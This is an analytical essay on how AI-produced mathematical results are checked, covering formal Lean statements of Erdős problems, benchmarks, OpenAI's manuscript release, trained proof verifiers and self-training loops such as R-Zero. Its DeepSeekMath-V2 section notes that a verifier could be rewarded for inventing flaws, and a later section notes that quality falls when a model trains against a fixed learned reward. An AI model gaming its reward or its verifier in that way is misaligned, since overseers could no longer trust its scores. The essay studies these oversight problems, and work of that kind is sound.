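Sometimes an original statement exists but doesn't settle what the problem is. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes such a case. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n.

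Read literally, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, both products equal n!·b!, so one divides the other, and the gap is b, which can be any number. Erdős is very unlikely to have meant this, but the statement on the Erdős problems website didn't make his intended question clear.

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof that resolved one version of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. Participants in the website's forum discussed which version Erdős had intended and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. On 6 January, Aristotle produced a proof of that version.

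The new theorem requires a and b to stay between εn and (1 − ε)n for some small positive ε, which rules out a = n. Under this condition, the gap can lie between any two chosen multiples of log n for infinitely many n.

The first proof was valid for its formal statement, so the kernel could not determine whether it was enough. People decided that by discussing the intended reading. Doing this after seeing a proof creates some risk of choosing whatever reading the proof fits, but here they chose a reading that the first proof did not fit.

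People also had to look for earlier solutions. One forum participant, who had often found published solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none this time. But the mathematician Carl Pomerance said that modifying his own earlier argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes problem 728 as open but minor, and solvable by known methods. Problem 397, from the same wave of AI solutions, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

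### Valid proofs of a different problem

The same thing has happened in a larger experiment. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. The agent resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved:

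- Problem 741 refers to "density", which has several meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third remains open.
- In problem 12, the agent settled two of the three parts.
- In problem 138, it resolved only a variant that Erdős had also posed.

Not all of these are mistakes in translation, since the library deliberately includes parts and variants of problems. But counting accepted proofs would have given nine, although only four of the problems Erdős posed were clearly settled. The original statement can also be wrong. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports the correction of a misprint in problem 1041, and a faithful translation would have reproduced it.

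Misstated formal problems tend to collect among a model's successes, because a missing condition often makes a formal statement easy to prove or refute. Wrong reference answers collect among the failures instead. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 formal statements are misstated in a way that makes them easy. A model that solves all 50 but only 2% of the other 950 produces 69 accepted proofs, of which 50 (72%) establish nothing of interest.

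A developer can at least wait for the proofs and then ask people to review only the 69 statements that the model solved. This works for a benchmark, but in training the model would receive its reward before anyone had reviewed the statement.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, uses formal statements to test models on unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation in Lean and Comparator accepts the proof. The test therefore needs no reference answers, and a conjecture is a fair task even if it is false.

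Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem. Some of the original problems contained several possible questions, so he chose the one that best captured the problem's spirit, usually the hardest.

In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI reports that the 18 statements are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but warns that "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist" and says it is seeking further expert review. The reviewer has to know both the mathematics and Lean, because an expert on the problem may not notice that a symbol in Lean has a slightly different meaning from the usual one.

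Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some of them with larger budgets, brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success | Counts towards the score |
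|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 | No |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 | Yes |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 | Yes |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

One of the successful attempts at problem 1 came in the main run. Epoch AI had used another model's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's, and the attempt turned out to cost more than $300. All the attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

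Most people could check the statement of Problem 1. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two work (1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums), but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough, so the answer is no. A reader can be confident of this without understanding the proof, which uses linear algebra and which Bloom later recast in terms of lattices.

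The models' failures are also some evidence that no missing condition made any of the other 63 conjectures trivial, since one of the five models would probably have noticed. But a statement can be wrong and still be hard, or even harder than Erdős intended, and we can't detect such errors from failed attempts.

AI can also do some of the work of reviewing statements. For the 200 problems in their benchmark, Yao and colleagues copied 93 Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, adapted 47 others and wrote 60 themselves. They adapted a statement if, for example, the existing version used a stronger constant than the posed problem. One AI agent then compared each statement with its source, while another looked for flaws in the Lean code. After up to two rounds of repairs, both agents approved 139 statements without reservation, and at least one still reported minor problems with the other 61.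 Automatic proof commands could neither prove nor refute any of the 200, so the crudest faults are unlikely. But the two agents may have missed the same errors, and Yao and colleagues report no human check that would show how many.

### What formalizing costs

The statement may be short, but someone has to write the whole proof in Lean. Epoch AI gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines were needed to prove a single deep theorem, which the 18-page version could cite but Mathlib lacked.

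A model can therefore find a correct argument and still fail on a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős, so low scores are hard to interpret as a measure of mathematical ability. It also means a pipeline that accepts only formally proved problems will favour subjects that Mathlib covers well.

Some problems can't be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions and need new ones. People have to check each new definition too, because a mistake in it could make every statement that uses it wrong. FrontierMath Erdős includes only conjectures that need short new definitions or none. Yao and colleagues found Lean statements for 16% of the research problems in their collection, although 93% of them are mathematical.

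Outside mathematics, there is often no agreed formal language for stating a problem. A physicist formalizing CritPt's spin problem would have had to choose between the two conventions for spins, which would have exposed the omission. It is much harder to see how to formalize the question of whether an experiment supports a medical claim. Miranda suspects that a sufficiently rich formal language could express even love, but he calls this a "hot take", and nobody has written the library it would require.

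### Solutions that a program can test

For some open problems, a solution is an object that a program can test directly, so nobody needs a formal proof. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built a benchmark of this kind, HorizonMath. It has 113 problems, most of them unsolved. AI agents compiled a long list of candidates from the research literature, and human experts refined it. The programs make three sorts of check:

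- If the problem asks for an exact formula for a number known only approximately, the program compares the formula's value with the number, usually to 20 digits.
- If it asks for something better than the best published example, such as a denser packing, the program measures the improvement.
- If it asks for an object that nobody has found, the program tests every required property. One such object is a square grid of 1s and −1s, of a particular size, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

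Most leading models score below 10%. Wang and colleagues report six new solutions, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

Passing the second or third check shows that the object has the tested properties, provided the program is correct. A matching number is weaker evidence. For example, e^(π√163) and the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 agree to more than 20 significant digits but aren't equal. Wang and colleagues therefore call matching formulas high-confidence conjectures. They also need a language model to reject formulas that merely hide a numerical calculation, which brings fallible judgment back into the process.

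FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch AI benchmark, has 50 problems, each with its own test program. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says some of these programs check only for strong numerical evidence. One program can test whether a model's method factors certain large numbers within a time limit, but not whether the method works in general. Epoch AI tests the programs on variants of the problems with known solutions, and counts a success only after a mathematician confirms it. Even so, according to *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough.

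A program can confirm that an object meets a problem's requirements but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of its open problems have no solution that a program could verify. In an ordinary benchmark, a request for an object that doesn't exist would count as a faulty problem. Nobody knows which of Epoch AI's problems are like this, so a model's failure could mean either that the problem has no such solution or that the model wasn't good enough to find it.

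### Proofs that people have to read

Most models still write most of their mathematics in ordinary language, so people have to check the argument as well as the question. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used Gemini, Google's model, to screen 700 conjectures listed as open on the Erdős website. The researchers settled the status of 13. Five of these, fewer than 1% of the conjectures screened, had apparently new solutions, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Checking the five proofs more carefully can't confirm that the solutions are new, because that depends on what else has been published.

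The First Proof project, which used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, gives a better idea of the labour involved. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and thirty expert referees reviewed them, two or three to each submission. That is 78 to 117 reviews for ten problems, and the organisers would have to repeat the reviewing for every new system. FrontierMath Erdős evaluated 340 attempts in its main run without requiring anyone to read a proof.

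The referees assessed things that Lean's kernel can't, including whether the work was new and clearly written and whether it cited earlier results accurately. They could also ask for a minor repair where Lean would have rejected the proof. Models can screen informal proofs before people read them, but a model's approval is a judgement that may be wrong.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, far more than experts could read quickly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

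About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the withdrawals, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes the cause. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and two others depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*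 relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while the later Infobae article credits outside experts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because it counts only what people had found in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one formally verified.

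Reading the rest may take a long time. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't understand the release's manuscript solving one of his favourite problems. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, readers of the manuscripts on those problems have no earlier statement to compare with the model's.

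A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the manuscript published with it. In September, OpenAI published a written solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The formal result may well be correct, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in the written proof.

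On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI described the result as part of another famous prize problem. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript while they checked the claim. They released the Lean code first, and the manuscript only after critics had objected to the secrecy.

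*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post very hostile to OpenAI, argues that the theorem doesn't settle even that part. The official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness unless they also establish further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit behaves as it should. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some value, but this fact doesn't identify the value.

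According to a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee assessing this result mainly confirmed that the Lean statement agrees with the claims in the text. The posts are polemical, but anyone can look up the exclusion in the official description. If the posts are right, the formal statement matches OpenAI's theorem, but that theorem isn't the one required for the prize.

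## Scoring answers that no available reviewer can check

More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof, and few people could follow the arguments. A developer who has neither a formal proof nor a qualified reader can still look for indirect evidence that an answer is right. They can test whether the solution helps with related problems that have known answers, or score it with a verifier model trained on solutions that people have marked.

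### Scoring a solution by how much it helps

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a separate project from ResearchMath-14K, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a score called Consequence-Based Utility. They expect a correct solution to contain a method that also works on similar problems, and a wrong solution to help less with them.

To score a candidate solution C to a question Q, a model reads both and then attempts a set of related problems, N(Q), with known answers. The utility of C is

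U(C) = (1/|N(Q)|) × Σ P(the model solves Q* after reading Q and C)

where |N(Q)| is the number of related problems and the sum runs over every problem Q* in the set. In practice, the model attempts each related problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the estimate of U. The formula doesn't need the answer to Q.

Suppose nobody could check how many ways there are to tile a floor of 2 squares by 10 with dominoes. Candidate A argues that the last column holds either one upright domino or the ends of two flat ones. The number of tilings for each length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths, which leads to 89. Candidate B claims that each extra column doubles the number, which leads to 512. The related problems ask for the tilings of a 2-by-7 floor (21) and the number of ways to climb eight stairs one or two at a time (34). With invented results for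 four attempts at each problem, the scores are:

| Candidate in the prompt | 2-by-7 floor | Eight stairs | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer 89 | 4 of 4 correct | 3 of 4 correct | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| B, answer 512 | 1 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The developer would prefer A, which is indeed right.

### The test on ExpertMath

Son and colleagues tested the method on ExpertMath, a set of 70 research-level questions and 122 related ones written by university faculty. Four leading models scored between 7% and 47% on the main questions, and there were 38 questions that none of them solved. Each question has one solution by an expert and nine by models, of which four are correct and five are wrong. Reviewers compared the models' final answers with the expert's and read the derivations.

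For comparison, the same models also judged each solution directly on a scale from 1 to 10. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so they needed about the same amount of computing. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct. A random choice would be right about half the time.

| Model | As a judge | With Consequence-Based Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% |
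| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% |

The nine-point gain for GPT-OSS-120B is about six questions out of at most 70, so some of it could be luck, but all four models improved. The judges did worst on the experts' own solutions, which are often terse. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one only 49% of the time, compared with 83% for the utility score.

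Filtering with the utility score lets through fewer wrong solutions than filtering with the judge, but it also rejects more correct ones. Suppose a developer accepts every solution that scores above the average for its question. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the developer would accept 90% of the models' correct solutions and 53% of the wrong ones. With the utility score, the developer would accept 52% of the correct solutions and between 8% and 14% of the wrong ones across the four models. If half of the candidates were wrong, about 37% of the solutions accepted using the judge would be wrong, compared with 13% to 21% using the utility score.

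Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average when GPT-OSS-120B judged them but below average on utility. Eighty skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 35 relied on a named result without deriving it or stating its conditions. A judge may accept such a solution because it looks polished, but it gives a solver little help. The sample included only cases in which the utility score was right and the judge was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the reverse happens.

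The related problems can't be so easy that the model solves them regardless of what it has read, or so hard that nothing it reads helps. On Daft-Math, a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time when acting as a judge and 85.6% of the time when using the utility score.

### When a wrong solution also helps

In the tiling example, suppose candidate C uses the same rule as A but has a mistake in the last addition, giving 99. A model that reads C learns the right rule and can solve both related problems, so C may score as highly as A. One of the wrong solutions in ExpertMath is similar. It correctly reduces the question to counting objects called left cells, but counts objects of another kind and gets 170 instead of 11,504. A model that knows how to count left cells could use the reduction and ignore the rest.

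The utility score is better at detecting a wrong method than a wrong last line. This is a serious weakness for checking reference answers, which can be wrong because of a small slip at the end, as with the Humanity's Last Exam question about four stars.

A wrong method can also happen to work on the related problems. If one of them had asked about a 2-by-2 floor, candidate B's doubling rule would have given the right answer, 2. And a correct solution can be useless to a solver if, for example, it states only that a computer counted 89 tilings.

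The score also compares solutions without checking the question, so some candidate will rank first even if the question is contradictory, as in a debate. Every pool in ExpertMath contained several correct solutions, but a pool for an unsolved problem may contain none.

### Who writes the related problems

Son and colleagues paid the faculty members about $600 to write each package of a main problem, its related problems and the solutions. At that price, packages for all 14,056 problems in ResearchMath-14K would cost about $8.4 million, although part of the fee covers writing the main problem, which that collection already has. With this method, people write and solve easier problems instead of judging solutions to hard ones.

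Using related questions to check answers may not be possible for a problem that nobody has solved. The authors knew the solution to the original problem, so they could design related questions that would become straightforward to anyone who understood it. Without a solution, an expert can only guess which easier problems depend on the same idea.

Models can write the related problems instead. Son and colleagues tried this with questions based on theorems from mathematics papers, keeping an answer only if three leading models agreed on it. GPT-OSS-20B then chose a correct solution 72% of the time when it scored solutions by utility and 45% of the time when it acted as a judge. But a model also decided which solutions counted as correct, so they present these results only as an illustration and leave tests on open problems to future work.

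### How well models judge Olympiad proofs

A trained verifier reads a solution and gives a verdict, without needing related problems. Developers want such verifiers for proofs because a proof has no short answer to compare with a reference.

Converting a proof problem into a question with a short answer makes the answer easy to mark but also easier to guess. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an undergraduate with modest competition experience answer these converted problems without writing proofs. On a set of inequalities, the student got 84% right with one minute per problem, mostly by trying special values.

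*Hard2Verify* measures how well verifiers judge full arguments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with the official solutions for reference. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, lacked sufficient support or built on an earlier mistake. The marking took more than 500 hours, an average of more than two and a half hours per solution.

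*Hard2Verify* compares 29 verifiers and finds that the weak ones approve almost every step. The rates below follow from its published averages. The last column shows the share of approved steps that would be wrong. Among all steps, 42% are wrong.

| Verifier | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps caught | Wrong steps among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 29% |
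| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 40% |

GPT-4.1's approval is almost no evidence that work is correct, though a developer who looked only at how often it approved correct work would think it an excellent verifier. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it only at a single point, and a fairly strong open verifier accepted the step.

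These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Letting a verifier reason for longer also helped, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the same model did not.

### Errors that the human markers missed

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain that voting fails when a model notices a subtle error in only one attempt out of eight, because the other seven outvote it. Their method therefore rejects a proof as soon as any attempt finds an error. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks in all.

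On 1,000 Olympiad solutions with human grades, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct solutions it rejected also rose, from 8% to 15%. Part of that increase comes from mistakes in the human grades, rather than from the extra false rejections that a stricter filter usually produces. Huang and colleagues reread some of the solutions that the graders had accepted and a verifier had rejected.

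| Verifier | Cases reread | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The sample is small, and the people rereading the proofs may have been influenced by knowing what the model had flagged. If these rereaders are right, tests based on human marks underrate the strongest verifiers, because a verifier loses points whenever it catches an error that the graders missed. Training on those marks would also teach a verifier to accept such errors.

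### Proof-RM: models mark and people sample

Training a verifier may take tens of thousands of examples, and having experts mark that many is too expensive. Yang and colleagues used models to mark most of the proofs and people to check samples. Three models together judged each proof five times, and the proof stayed in the collection only if all five judgements agreed.

The group then sorted the proofs by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the kind of prompt that model received. People checked three successive samples from each combination, and the models' marks had to match theirs at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time. If a combination failed at any stage, the group discarded all of it. This produced 20,904 marked proofs in about 100 hours. The group estimates that the method saved over 90% of the time needed to check every proof.

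Checking whole combinations can expose a model that is consistently wrong about one style of proof. But the samples could be as small as 30 proofs. If people agreed with the models on 27 of 30, the combination would pass, though the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%.

The largest verifier trained on this collection agreed with human experts on 82.4% of the proofs in the group's own test, up from 72.5% before training. Its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.3% on proofs that another team had collected and marked. Two of the models that supplied the training marks, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 75% on the first test. The verifier could do better than them partly because five matching judgements are more reliable than one.

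Achieving that reliability meant leaving out of the training set the proofs on which the models disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge. But the first test included such proofs, so the verifier's gains aren't confined to easy cases.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: automatic marks replace human ones

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that went further and eventually stopped using human marks. Its developers started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of them as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one.

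The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier predicted s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. But this reward depended only on the score, so the verifier could invent flaws in a bad proof, miss the real ones, and still get the full reward if its score matched the expert's.

To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's lists of flaws, and the group trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The verifier's reward then depended on both giving a correct score and listing flaws that the meta-verifier classified as real. The average quality of its lists, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

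The verifier in turn provided the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As that model improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues first showed the experts the verifier's objections to speed up the marking, and then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier assesses every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority must confirm the flaw.
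3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets full marks.
5. In the remaining cases, the group discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Automatic marks replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic marks "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't say how many proofs the experts checked, how often they agreed, or whether agreement was lower on harder proofs. These figures would be the best available evidence on whether it was safe to stop human marking at that point.

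Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses will almost certainly find it. But repetition doesn't reveal flaws that the verifier never recognises, which is also the problem with a critic that shares the generator's blind spots. Under step 4, a proof with such a flaw gets full marks, and training on that score teaches the next verifier to accept the flaw. Majority-vote labels carry a similar risk, because a mistake shared by most of the answers becomes the reference answer.

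The finished system's results are indirect evidence that this didn't ruin the training. Experts who marked its best proofs judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. The proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 of the system's own checks, and on other problems it usually identified real flaws in its attempts. But experts could mark all these proofs, and Shao and colleagues describe research-level mathematics as a goal that still poses significant challenges.

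### From problems people can check to problems they can't

Using such a verifier on research problems assumes that what it learned from proofs people could mark still holds for proofs nobody can mark. Researchers study two versions of this assumption. Easy-to-hard generalization means a model trained on easy problems also does well on hard ones. Weak-to-strong generalization means a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and outperforms that supervisor. The supervisor is usually another model, which stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

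In the best-known early result, from 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, though generally not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. A strong model can do this if it has already learned enough to infer what the labels are meant to express and doesn't simply copy their mistakes.

More recent work has reduced the harm from bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small predictor to identify, from the weak model's internal states, which of its labels are probably right, and then trains the strong model only on those. In several subject areas, the strong model did almost as well as it did with correct labels. Strong students could also teach still stronger ones, and this chain worked better than learning directly from the first teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong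 Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the strong model. They trained a classifier to identify questions the strong model can answer by itself, and used the strong model's own answers for those. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks, and the classifier also worked on other tasks and difficulty levels.

These results are encouraging, but if the weak supervisor's labels are least reliable on the hardest problems, a filter will remove mostly those problems. The strong model then trains on easier problems and has to generalize to harder ones.

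Generalizing from easier problems to harder ones is less dependable. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe earlier findings on it as mixed. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of models had answered them, rather than by people's sense of difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard questions didn't consistently improve results across the full range. They studied models that answer questions rather than verifiers, but a verifier trained only on proofs that people can mark faces a similar gap between those proofs and the harder ones it has to score.

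*Hard2Verify* provides more direct evidence. The open verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in solutions from an older collection with many easier problems, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The newer solutions are also more open-ended and come from stronger models, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who tested the verifier only on the older collection would have greatly overestimated it.

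A verifier may also need to be fairly good at solving the problems it judges. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), better solvers were better verifiers on problems of medium difficulty, but verification stopped improving on the hardest ones. Even the best solvers among the verifiers succeeded on no more than about 60% of attempts at those problems. The ExpertMath results are somewhat more hopeful. Both judging and the utility score still separated right from wrong solutions to questions that the model almost never solved, although the judges' advantage over chance shrank sharply on those questions and the utility score's did not.

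Research problems may be unfamiliar as well as hard. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that unfamiliar material makes weak supervision even weaker. It proposes using several weak models as supervisors and starting training on examples where they agree. The strong model usually learned to rely most on the best supervisor without being told which it was. The method depends on at least one supervisor being reasonably good, and on their agreement not coming from a shared mistake.

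A verifier that ranks existing solutions well may fail when a generator trains against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a simple model to show that if a verifier's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions gives about half the improvement that a perfect verifier would. The paper contrasts this with a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a model against a fixed learned reward. The reward kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier as the proof writer improves, which should delay such a decline. In the last two rounds, however, the new marks used to train the verifier came from its own analyses, so any kind of flaw it couldn't detect would have gone uncorrected.

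## Training on self-generated problems without a human check

DeepSeekMath-V2 stopped using human marks partway through its training, but people had written its problems and marked its first proofs. Other systems use no people from the start. A model writes the problems, a copy of it supplies the reference answers, and both go straight into training. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example.

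### How R-Zero makes its own training set

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes practice questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the share of the ten answers that match it is the agreement, s.
2. The Challenger learns to write questions that split the Solver's votes. Its reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is 1 when half of the answers match the label and 0 when they all do. A question loses some of this reward if many others in the batch have similar wording.
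3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if between three and seven answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The updated Challenger and Solver then start the next round. The label takes the place of a reference answer, and no person or outside program checks it.

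Training a model on problems it generates itself, without a human check, works at first. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. The benchmarks have their own answer keys, so the measured gain does not depend on the model's own grading.

### Three questions with the same agreement

Suppose the Solver answers these three questions, with invented votes.

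| Question | Right answer | Votes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both? | 401 | 401 five times, 467 three times, 533 twice | 401 |
| A car climbs a hill at 30 km/h and returns the same way at 60 km/h. What is its average speed in km/h? | 40 | 45 five times, 40 four times, 50 once | 45 |
| A rectangular garden has whole-number sides and a perimeter of 20 metres. What is its area in square metres? | None, since 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 are all possible | 25 five times, 24 three times, 21 once, 16 once | 25 |

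The first question is sound and has the right label, the second is sound but has a wrong label, and the third is ill-posed. The agreement is 0.5 for all three, so the Challenger gets the full reward for each, and all three pass the filter. If the Solver answers a question correctly ten times out of ten, the Challenger gets no reward for it and the question does not pass.

The training method compares the Solver's answers to each question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It therefore pushes the Solver towards 45 and away from 40 on the car question, and teaches it to assume a square on the garden question. The effect is strongest when about half of the answers earn a reward, which is the split the Challenger learns to produce.

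A misprint in an ordinary answer key does less damage than a wrong majority-vote label. If the key gave 4,000 km/h for the car, every answer would earn 0, and the Solver would learn nothing because all its answers scored the same. A wrong majority-vote label comes from the Solver's own answers, so it rewards a mistake the Solver already makes often.

Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. The filter would remove a question that got ten different answers. But it also removes sound questions that the Solver finds easy, and like any difficulty filter it can raise the share of faulty questions among those that remain. Without the filter, the model's average score fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% on general reasoning. The filter's benefit could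 come from choosing questions of a useful difficulty rather than from removing bad ones.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, also require the leading answer to be well ahead of the runner-up. With an illustrative threshold of 1.5 times as many votes, the filter would drop the car question (five votes to four) but keep the garden question (five to three). This rule can catch a contested label, but not an ill-posed question on which the Solver usually makes the same guess.

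### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues compared samples of R-Zero's labels with answers from GPT-4o. In the first round 79% matched, in the second 69% and in the third 63%. Wei and colleagues used human-verified answers as the standard and found a similar decline in an unguided loop, from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

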